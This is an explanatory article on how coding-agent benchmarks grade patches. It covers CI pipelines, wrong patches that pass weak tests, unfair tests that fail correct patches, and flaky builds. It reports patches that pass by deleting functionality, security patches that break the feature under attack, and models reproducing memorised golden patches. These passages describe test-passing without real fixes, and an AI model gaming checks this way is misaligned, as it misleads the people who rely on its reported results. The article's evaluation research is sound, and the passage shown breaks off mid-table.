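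On that measure, most of the 20 models scored below 0.25, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5. The Claude Opus series also led on EvoScore, GLM-5 performed strongly, and newer models always beat older ones from the same company. When γ was changed to give later rounds more weight, the GPT, DeepSeek and MiniMax models dropped in the rankings, Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose, and Claude and Doubao barely moved. Most models completed fewer than half of the tasks.

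Chen and colleagues also compared the models' successful solutions with the human code. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the humans on Pylint, a common linter, but all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that penalises complicated logic. A linter in the pipeline would have enforced the standard that most of these models already met.

Newer agents still struggle with successive changes, though regressions may not be the main reason. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built features in two to ten stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. They were not told whether a stage had passed its hidden tests. Across 73 tasks, the agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 83.6% to 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra from 67.1% to 37.0%.

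Wang and colleagues found that among runs in which the finished feature worked, only 3.3% had broken the software's existing behaviour. The more common problem was an early error that the agent never noticed. Agents passed the new tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a success but in 22.6% of those that followed a failure. The 3.3% figure doesn't contradict SWE-CI's low zero-regression rates, because Wang and colleagues checked for regressions in the finished code, whereas SWE-CI counts a test that fails in any round, even if the model repairs it later.

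Their results also show directly how often narrow testing misses failures. Of the 273 runs in which the code passed the tests for the last stage, 69 (25.3%) then failed the tests for the whole feature, and a grader that tested only the latest change would have accepted them.

### One verdict or separate results

Under all-or-nothing grading, a sound fix with one formatting error scores zero, the same as a useless patch. The table below compares four invented patches for `parse_duration`. The new test covers "1h30m". The old test for empty text is in a different file, so selected-test grading does not run it.

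| Patch | Build | Linter | New test | Old test | Selected tests | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an unused import | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Handles "1h30m", crashes on empty text | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Adds only a comment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct and tidy | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

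The pipeline correctly rejects the second patch, which the selected unit tests accept. But it gives the first patch, which needs one line deleted, the same result as the third, which does nothing.

Partial credit does not solve this. The first three patches, including the comment, each pass three of the four checks, so a score based on the fraction passed would give them all 0.75. Alongside its win rate, SwingArena reports the average share of the project's checks that a patch passes, and the four main models scored between 0.54 and 0.68. Such scores are hard to interpret because a patch that changes nothing still passes every check that the old code passed. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) points out that, in the extreme case, an attempt that implements nothing passes every security test. It reports the rates for working code, secure code and code that is both, and treats the last as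 the main result.

A more useful report would compare each check's result with its result on the old code. With the first patch, the new test goes from failing to passing and the linter goes from passing to failing, while the comment changes neither result. This comparison extends the idea of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests to the rest of the pipeline. It takes more compute, because every check has to run even after an earlier one has failed. In the `parse_duration` workflow as its developers wrote it, the linter would stop the job before anyone could learn that the first patch works.

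In CI-Repair-Bench, Muna and colleagues count a failure type as repaired only if the entire workflow passes, so the results by type do not show how often a model fixes each kind of problem. A model that corrects the formatting but leaves a dependency conflict gets no credit for either. This rule most affects cases with several problems. The 107 cases that GPT-5-mini repaired have an average of 1.2 labels each, compared with 1.7 for the 460 it did not repair. Some of the difference between types may therefore come from which problems tend to occur together.

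Even a single pass-or-fail verdict depends on how the grader combines the checks. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), a study of pull requests made with coding agents, counts a CI run as successful only if every check ended in "success". Under that rule, one skipped check makes the run unsuccessful, although GitHub would allow the same change to be merged.

The single verdict is still well justified when the task is to make the pipeline pass. In CI-Repair-Bench, the model has the log of the failed run, and a human contributor whose code failed the linter would not be able to merge either. The single verdict is harder to justify when the model gets a bug report and cannot run the project's linter. A failure then reflects the project's rules and the tools the benchmark provides as much as the model's ability to fix the bug.

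Some benchmarks already report these results separately. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which tests agents on app development, records whether the agent changed anything, whether the first build worked and whether the app behaved correctly, and leaves code-quality measurements out of the leaderboard score. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that FrontierCode publishes a combined score for correctness and quality beside the plain rate of correct solutions. A CI-based benchmark of bug fixes could likewise report the share of patches that pass every behaviour test and the share that also pass the remaining checks. If a model scored 50% on the first and 30% on the second, two fifths of the patches that passed the behaviour tests would have failed another check.

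## Incorrect patches that pass

A green pipeline shows that the patched code gave the expected results for the tested inputs. How strongly this suggests that the patch is correct depends on which behaviour the tests cover, whether their expected results are right, and whether the environment ran them properly. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate questions in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of 33 studies published in November. A wrong patch passes if the tests never run the faulty code or don't check the result that is wrong.

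### Executed code and checked code

Suppose a car park charges 2 euros for the first hour and 1 euro for each further hour or part of an hour. A model writes this function, in which `//` divides and rounds down:

```python
def parking_fee(minutes):
    if minutes <= 60:
        return 2
    extra_hours = (minutes - 60) // 60 + 1
    return 2 + extra_hours
```

The function correctly returns 3 euros for a 90-minute stay but is wrong at the boundary between two hours. A 120-minute stay includes one extra hour and should also cost 3 euros, but the function counts two extra hours and returns 4.

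Whether a test catches this depends on its input and on its assertion, the statement that compares the result with an expected value.

| Input and assertion | Runs the last two lines? | Catches the error? |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes, fee equals 2 | No | No |
| 90 minutes, fee equals 3 | Yes | No, the result is right for this input |
| 120 minutes, fee is above 0 | Yes | No, the assertion allows 4 |
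| 120 minutes, fee equals 3 | Yes | Yes |

Many projects measure coverage, the share of lines that the tests execute. With only the first test, a coverage report would show that the last two lines never ran. Adding the second or third test brings coverage to 100% but doesn't reveal the error. The rest of the pipeline would not catch it either, because the function builds, follows the style rules and always returns a whole number.

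### Plausible and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair found incorrect patches that passed tests long before language models could write patches. Their systems generated many candidate edits and kept those that passed the project's tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch plausible if it produces the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct only if it also removes the defect.

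The developers of GenProg, a well-known repair system, had reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches was plausible, because some acceptance tests checked only that the patched program returned exit code zero and ignored its output. These exit codes came from the program under repair and did not reflect the result of any assertion, unlike the test runners' exit codes that SWE-Factory reads.

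Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Deleting a feature that crashes removes the crash, and the patch passes if no test requires the feature to work. Qi and colleagues built a tool, Kali, that could only remove functionality, and it found plausible patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18. After they corrected the test scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches, GenProg produced no patches for those defects.

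Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured this overfitting on small student programs that had two independent test suites. GenProg used one suite to search for patches, and the researchers then ran the patched programs on the other. The median patch passed every test used in the search but only 75% of the held-out tests. Patches were better when the suite used in the search covered more of the program. The students' own repairs also overfit the tests, and the repair tools did no worse than the students.

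SWE-bench hides its tests, so a model cannot use them to search for a patch, as GenProg did with its tests. But current agents often write their own tests and revise a patch until it passes them. In an experiment Wu and colleagues describe, 176 of GPT-4o's first patches passed a set of model-written tests, but 58 of those patches (33%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After GPT-4o used the model-written tests to revise its patches, 198 passed them, but 71 of those (36%) failed the hidden tests.

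### Searching for wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified

The largest audit of accepted patches so far is *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026). The team collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard. They then wrote stronger tests in two stages and regraded the patches.

The first stage looks for code that the tests never run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the golden patch and the original tests, and writes initial new tests. It then generalizes any tests that depend on incidental details of the golden patch, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program slicing tool finds the lines that can affect the lines the golden patch changed, or be affected by them. It does this by following the flow of data and control in both directions, within the same function or class. If a patch changed how `parking_fee` calculates `extra_hours`,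 the slice would include the `if` that decides whether the calculation runs and the `return` that uses its result. A coverage tool shows which lines in the slice no test has reached, and GPT-5 writes tests for them.

The second stage looks for faults in code that the tests do run. It adapts mutation testing, in which testers plant faults in a program to see whether its tests fail. GPT-5 rewrites the golden patch into versions that pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the golden patch. If a faulty version passes all the tests written so far, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails, GPT-5 loosens the test that it failed.

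One task, from the web framework Django, was to make the code that starts a PostgreSQL database client pass the password in an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the golden patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed it but failed an added test with a password that was not text.

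The new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%). They rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others.

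Covering more code made little difference by itself. GPT-5's initial tests strengthened 190 tasks, adding tests for uncovered lines raised the total to 198, and using the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251. A project that increased its coverage without tightening its assertions would probably still accept many of these patches.

Harder tasks did not have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which the best agent solved 45.89% of all tasks. Scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified.

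The 19.78% figure is reliable only if the added tests are. A manual inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 whose new tests required behaviour specific to the golden patch, and the researchers corrected those tests before calculating the main results. Excluding the 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2% of the original 11,041, so the finding does not depend on the corrections. Some individual rejections are still debatable. The paper's summary of the Django issue does not mention non-text passwords, and although a crash on a numeric password is a real fault, some maintainers would consider it minor.

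### Why the audits report different rates

Two audits from 2025 also compared accepted patches with the golden patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests and looked for tests on which an agent's patch and the golden patch gave different results. Two of the researchers then reviewed each difference. The team found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed on those tasks, 92 (15.7%) failed the new tests.

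The new tests rejected 170 of 599 passing patches on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that shares some tasks with SWE-bench Verified. All 170 were for 23 tasks with inadequate tests. One of the Lite tasks is to make a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a plotting library, handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both inputs, so a patch passed even though it raised an error when only one input had missing values.

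UTBoost also found wrong patches that passed because of parser errors rather than weak assertions. SWE-bench's log parser misread some test names, for example when a Django test took up two lines in the log, which let 79 wrong patches pass on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's headline total of 345 wrong patches includes patches accepted through parser errors and combines results from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite.

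*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* examines 877 passing patches by three tools. Running all the developers' tests rejected 68 of them (7.8%), which is the best available estimate of how many more patches a pipeline's full test suite would reject. The researchers then used their own tool, PatchDiff, which prompts a model to write tests that pass with either the generated patch or the golden patch but fail with the other. It found that 260 of the 877 (29.6%) behaved differently from the golden patch.

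The researchers inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently. They found 22 incorrect and four correct, and were uncertain about the other 51 because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question. One clearly incorrect patch was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating a point, even if the coordinates were real. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted imaginary coordinates as well.

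If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are incorrect. Adding the 23 that only the full test suite caught brings the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. According to the paper, these patches inflate the tools' scores by 6.2 points (abstract) or 6.4 points (body). If all the uncertain patches were also incorrect, the share would be about 31%.

| Audit | Passing patches examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
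| UTBoost | 584, all on 26 tasks with inadequate tests | 15.7% fail the new tests |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041, across the benchmark | 19.8% fail the new tests |
| PatchDiff study, full test suite | 877, across the benchmark | 7.8% fail |
| PatchDiff study, generated tests | The same 877 | 29.6% behave differently |
| PatchDiff study, extrapolation from 77 | The same 877 | About 11% incorrect |

The first two rates are similar but measure different things, because UTBoost's 15.7% excludes every task whose tests seemed adequate. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's tests on their own 11,041 patches, the tests rejected 105, or 1.0%. The PatchDiff figures cover the whole benchmark, but for only three tools.

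Of the 22 patches judged incorrect in the PatchDiff sample, 11 passed every test the developers had written. Running the full suite would have caught the other 11. The sample is small and includes only patches that PatchDiff had flagged, but it shows that running a full pipeline reduces the number of incorrect patches that pass without eliminating them.

### Stopping the exploit without repairing the program

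Benchmarks of security repairs often rely on a single demonstration exploit, an input or short program that triggers the vulnerability. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *PATCHEVAL* that the earlier benchmark ExtractFix runs only a security test. Their benchmark also tests whether the software still works, because a patch can block an attack by breaking the feature under attack.

To measure how much this matters, Le, Shi and Xing assembled 112 security-related bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust for *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (October 2026). They ran each patch against the exploit ten times, then against the project's existing tests, and finally against the tests the developers had added with their own fix. The last column below gives the share of exploit-stopping patches that failed those added tests.

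| Model | Stops the exploit | Passes existing tests | Passes added tests | Stops the exploit but fails added tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Opus 4.7 failed the developers' new tests in about two cases in five, although the task looks almost solved when patches are checked only against the exploit. The existing tests barely separated good repairs from bad ones, since about 95% of patches passed them regardless of the model. A project's pipeline before the fix contains only those existing tests, so a benchmark that added one exploit to it would accept most of the patches that the developers' new tests reject.

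A bug in PHP's `range()` function shows how an incorrect patch can pass. The function builds a list of values between two endpoints, and it crashed on `range(9.9, [])` because it treated a value that was not text as text. The developers corrected the faulty type check. A defensive patch could instead raise an error just before the crash, unless both endpoints are text. Both patches prevent the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` and convert the text to a number, and the defensive patch rejects it. Only the test that the developers added with their fix catches this mistake.

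Showing the model the exploit widened the gap between stopping the exploit and passing the developers' tests. When Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the exploit's source code in the 62 Go cases, the share of patches that stopped the exploit rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Smith and colleagues similarly found that, for GenProg, passing the tests available during repair was a poor guide to passing independent ones.

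A correct patch can fail the developers' tests, because those tests can check a detail that the bug report left open. Some of the 33 patches by Opus 4.7 that stopped the exploit but failed the added tests may therefore be acceptable. The defensive patch in the PHP example is clearly wrong, however, because it breaks a use that the language is meant to allow.

### How many passes are wrong

The share of passing patches that are wrong depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose a model writes 60 correct patches and 40 wrong ones, and all the correct patches and a quarter of the wrong ones pass. Of the 70 patches that pass, 10 (14%) are wrong.

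In general, let c be the share of patches that are correct and f the share of wrong patches that pass. If every correct patch passes, then

wrong share of passes = f(1 − c) / (c + f(1 − c))

The table gives this share for three levels of skill and three test suites.

| Correct patches | Suite passes 10% of wrong patches | Suite passes 25% | Suite passes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 50% | 67% |
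| 60% | 6% | 14% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

On the same tests, a passing patch from a weak model is much less likely to be correct than one from a strong model, because the weak model submits more wrong patches for each correct patch. When the test suite passes a quarter of wrong patches, half of the weakest model's passing patches are wrong, compared with 3% of the strongest model's.

Weak tests also narrow the gap between models' scores. If a model solves a share c of tasks correctly and a share f of its incorrect patches pass, its score is c + f(1 − c). When f is the same for two models, the difference between their scores is the true difference multiplied by (1 − f). For example, if f is 25%, models that are right 20% and 60% of the time score 40% and 70%, so a true gap of 40 points becomes 30.

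The value of f probably differs between models, since a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to detect. In the SWE-ABS results, the leading agent's score of 78.80% represents 394 solved tasks, of which 311 also passed the stronger tests. If the stronger tests classified every patch correctly, and the original tests rejected no correct patch, the agent failed 189 tasks and the original tests accepted its patches for 83 of them. That puts f at roughly 44% for this agent, well above the quarter in the example.

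Tools with similar scores can also differ in how many of their passing patches behave differently from the golden patch. In the PatchDiff study, LearnByInteract scored 60.2% and had 97 such patches, while OpenHands scored 53.0% and had 72. Removing them all would shrink the gap from 7.2 points to 2.2. This overcorrects, because some of the removed patches are fine, but it shows that a lead of a few points can depend on how strict the tests are with unusual patches.

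### Stricter tests and valid alternatives

Adding tests can only reduce the number of accepted patches or leave it unchanged, and some of the newly rejected patches may be correct. A lower score under stricter tests therefore does not prove that the old score was inflated.

This risk is greatest when the golden patch supplies the expected results. For example, the car park's price list gives no fee for a stay of zero minutes. If the golden patch returns 0 and a test generator turns that into an assertion, `parking_fee` fails for returning 2, although either answer is consistent with the price list. The 51 uncertain patches in the PatchDiff study raise the same problem.

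Yu and colleagues report that 53 SWE-ABS tasks (10.6%) have over-specific tests, and they call this percentage the false-negative rate. Wu and colleagues point out that it counts tasks with a faulty test rather than correct patches that a test rejected. The share of correct patches that SWE-ABS rejects could be higher or lower than 10.6%.

Wu and colleagues recount an older experiment that ran randomly generated tests on 638 patches for Java bugs, using the developers' fixes as the reference. The tests caught 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. They also flagged 16 of the 257 patches labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 were wrong and six were false alarms. Stricter testing was clearly worthwhile there, but someone had to read the disputed patches to tell the real errors from the false alarms.

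For this reason, Wu and colleagues ask evaluators to record five kinds of evidence with each judgement about a patch. The examples in the last column apply their list to pipelines.

| Kind of evidence | What to record | Example for a CI benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and exposure of the tests | Who wrote the tests and when, and what the model saw of them or their results | Whether the model had the failed run's log |
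| Scope of behaviour | Which behaviour, inputs and components the tests sample | Whether every test file ran or only the edited ones |
| Basis of the expected results | Whether they come from a requirement, the golden patch or a model | Whether the fee for 120 minutes comes from the price list or from existing code |
| Integrity of the run | Software versions, skipped tests, errors, timeouts and repeats | Whether a job timed out before its tests finished |
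| Final judgement | Who decided and by what rule, with disagreements and uncertain cases | Whether a person confirmed that a rejected patch breaks a stated requirement |

The five kinds do not add up to a score, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. For example, the tests for 45 and 90 minutes would still pass the faulty `parking_fee` even if their results were perfectly repeatable. Wu and colleagues have not yet measured whether different people would fill in the record in the same way. The record's most immediate use is to keep uncertain cases visible. To report a single pass rate, evaluators have to count each of PatchDiff's 51 uncertain patches as right or wrong, and the estimated share of wrong passes ranges from 11% to 31% depending on that choice.

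## Correct patches that fail

A grader can also reject a patch that does everything the task asked. Sometimes a check requires something the task never stated, so a correct patch fails on every run. Other times the checks are fair, but the run fails because of a slow machine, a lost network connection or a shortage of memory, and the same patch might pass on a later run. Rewriting the task fixes only the first problem.

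### Unstated requirements in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, partly because some of SWE-bench's tests rejected correct fixes. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many unfair tests remained after this screening. The company selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

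A review of 138 tasks found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

One of the strict tests comes from Pylint. The issue is a request for Pylint's diagram tool to show the types programmers declare in their code. The human fix added a function, `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. As in the `parse_duration` example, a correct patch that uses another name fails.

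The other main fault is that some tests check for fixes the issue doesn't mention, as in one SymPy task. The function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder, and according to the issue, it misses the root 0 in some cases. The human pull request fixed this problem and two others in the same function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two problems.

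The 59.4% applies only to a sample of tasks that a model often failed. Unfair tests cause failures, so such a sample will contain a higher share of them than the benchmark as a whole. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%, would be flawed. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low, which is compatible with a high rate among the failures. The top-scoring model, at 80.9%, left about 95 tasks unsolved. If those included all 82 flawed tasks, the flawed tasks would account for most of its failures.

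### How failed tasks differ from the rest

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared flawed tasks across levels of difficulty. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, where the model's reward depends on hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined each assertion in the fail-to-pass tests and marked those that might reject a correct patch. For each marked assertion, a coding agent wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the golden patch in the disputed detail. The researchers counted a task as flawed only if the tests rejected such a patch and at least one of the two models judged the patch a reasonable reading of the issue.

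By this rule, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) were flawed. About half of these involved behaviour not requested in the issue. Unspecified function names and other interfaces, exact strings, and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth.

The team then had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt each of 512 sampled tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A benchmark builder who treats unsolved tasks as the hardest will therefore collect many that are merely unfair.

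Models decided which alternative patches were reasonable, so the exact rates are uncertain. Two researchers checked 45 marked assertions without knowing the verdicts, and both judged in 33 cases that the issue left the detail open. Repairing the tasks provided better evidence. When the team added the missing requirement to the task description, the small model's successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight, while the average on remeasured, unchanged tasks did not change. For one task from the Python library moto, adding a single sentence raised successes from zero to seven.

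The faults also affect training. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks than models trained on the same number of original tasks of similar difficulty. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gain was 2.7 points.

### Passing with a remembered fix

A model that saw the human fix during training can pass an unfair test that a skilled newcomer would fail. In one Django task, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 solved the task and wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

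To test whether other models had memorized parts of the benchmark, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had access to the golden patch and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns. For the strongest examples, another model checked that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. Each of the three models reproduced the golden patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one Django task, Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its line number.

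This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but it does not show how many points memory adds to a score. The effect is probably largest on tasks with unfair tests. A model can often fix an ordinary bug without having seen the answer, but on the Pylint task it needs the name `get_annotation`, which even a skilled model can't reliably guess. Unfair tests therefore lower scores less for models that saw more of the project's later history. Any benchmark built from public repositories has this problem, including those that run whole pipelines.

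### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to the summary of *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional engineer reviewed every task, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. In July 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 731 public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and withdrew its recommendation.

An automated filter first marked 286 tasks as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Agents then investigated each one in its repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27.4% of all 731 tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both counts omit any broken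 tasks it missed.

The "broken" label covers both tasks that can fail correct patches and tasks that can pass incomplete ones. Overly strict tests and descriptions that were misleading or omitted requirements could make correct patches fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project that asks for one space where the hidden test expects two. Other tests covered too little and let incomplete patches pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose it for 4.1%.

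The best model had passed 80.3% of these 731 tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. With the engineers' count, the minimum is 105. Weak tests and remembered fixes could both explain some of these passes. The audit therefore doesn't show that honest scores are limited to 70%.

### Corrected versions

Benchmark maintainers have since repaired many of these tasks. In the most thorough revision, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

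| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| Fault in the grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Incorrect patches pass |
| Description gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
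| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The first three rows contain 403 of the 480 changed tasks. Correct patches had not necessarily failed on all 403, because 223 of the repairs only changed grading files, for example by narrowing which tests a script runs.

Dan and colleagues' main rule was to correct the description and leave the tests alone. In one task, a security scanner has to list the applications on a Mac. The original description said to use the folder name when the scanner cannot read an application's name, so models reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The repaired description says to remove the ".app" ending, and all five systems in the comparison then solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done. To check each repair from the audits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the golden patch wrote a solution from the new description.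 The repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

This is a better check than running the golden patch again, because it tests whether someone can pass using only the description. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. Stronger models and discarded tasks explain some of the rise over earlier scores, but failures on the unrepaired tasks were clearly a poor measure of models' limits.

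Other groups made smaller corrections. Dan and colleagues describe a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which refined 102 tasks flagged by public reports and outside audits. Its builders checked their changes by running models on the tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, excludes 113 defective tasks and uses the other 618. Exclusion takes little work, but it discards tasks that one more sentence would have made fair. The three versions contain different tasks or descriptions, so their scores are not interchangeable.

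Adding tests can undo this work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a model wrote extra tests to catch incorrect patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the golden patch. Running each new test on the golden patch filters out these tests, but not tests that accept the golden patch and reject other correct fixes, like the Pylint one.

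### Requirements that come with a full pipeline

A full pipeline adds requirements that no issue mentions. Whether they are fair depends on what the model can find out. Zhang and colleagues do not count a requirement, such as a naming convention, as a fault if the model could infer it from the repository. By that standard, a style rule in the linter's configuration file is fair to a model that can read the file.

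Checks that cover the whole repository can fail a patch for reasons unrelated to it. Suppose a workflow always installs the newest version of its linter, and a new release adds a rule that some untouched file violates. From then on, every patch fails, including the golden patch.

A coverage threshold can also reject correct code. Suppose a project has 1,000 lines, its tests execute 900 of them, and the pipeline requires 90% coverage. The golden patch adds ten lines, all of which the contributor's new tests execute, so coverage rises to 90.1%. A model fixes the same bug with 20 lines, but the tests execute only 12 of them because they never reach the model's sensible error handling. Coverage falls to 89.4% and the patch fails. The model could have written more tests, but it has little reason to when the benchmark supplies its own hidden tests.

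Some pipeline rules have nothing to do with code. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) examined failures that later disappeared without a change to the code. They traced 16 of them to workflow policies, because the pull request lacked a required label, had no approval or was still a draft. In 12 of the 16, someone fixed the problem by adding a label. A benchmark has no maintainer to do this, so its builders have to remove such checks from the workflow.

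### How often the same code gives different results

Ge and Zhang collected about 4.9 million GitHub Actions builds from 1,960 Java projects. Developers had rerun 52,610 of them for reasons other than a routine approval step. In 35,634 of these (67.7% of the rerun builds, or about 0.7% of all builds), at least one job both failed and succeeded on the same code. Developers often chose to rerun a build because they already suspected a chance failure, so the 67.7% doesn't apply to builds in general. The 0.7% is a minimum because it leaves out flaky builds that nobody reran.

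Flaky tests caused 65% of the chance failures, network problems 15.8% and trouble fetching dependencies 6.3%. The rest came from many smaller causes, including expired access tokens, rate limits on outside services and memory shortages.

Timing faults often arise when a test waits a fixed period for other work to finish. If a test allows one second for a background task, it may pass on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Fragile tests caused 19% of SwingArena's sampled failures, and some of those tests had this fault. Tests can also fail because of the date. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* removed tests that required the year to be 2025, according to its maintainers' notes.

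A test that needs the network can fail a correct patch because it depends on an outside server. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, describes changes to benchmark containers and graders made because outside package registries rate-limited dependency downloads. Turning the network off makes results more repeatable, but any test that fetches a web page then fails for every patch.

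Dependencies also change. A workflow that allows any recent version of a library may install a new release that behaves differently, so even a case that passed CI-Repair-Bench's stability check can break months later. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. Changes in packages, websites or other outside resources affected 43% of the faulty tasks. The faults surfaced within months of release, although the benchmark had already gone through human review and attempts to exploit it.

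The selected tests in SWE-bench give much more consistent results when they run in a fixed container. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded 1,929 old patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks, running each three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Under the normal four-processor setting, only two patches gave inconsistent results, both on the same task. The patches came from three repositories, so other projects may be less stable.

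Ding and colleagues found 23 new verdicts that differed from the original ones. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which could not work in the offline containers, and seven followed a change to the official list of required tests. The other seven, all on one Django task, remained unexplained and did not recur on a second machine. When the team switched to rebuilt container images, the verdict changed for 16 of the 1,929 patches (0.8%). A patch can therefore get the same verdict on every run in one environment and a different verdict in an older one.

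These measurements hold the patch constant, but most differences between two benchmark runs arise because the agent writes a new patch each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they chose. Better tests or machines would not remove that variation.

### Memory, processors and time limits

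Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment in which the company ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings and changed nothing else. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system had treated these amounts as hard limits and stopped any container that exceeded them, even briefly.

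| Resource limit | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
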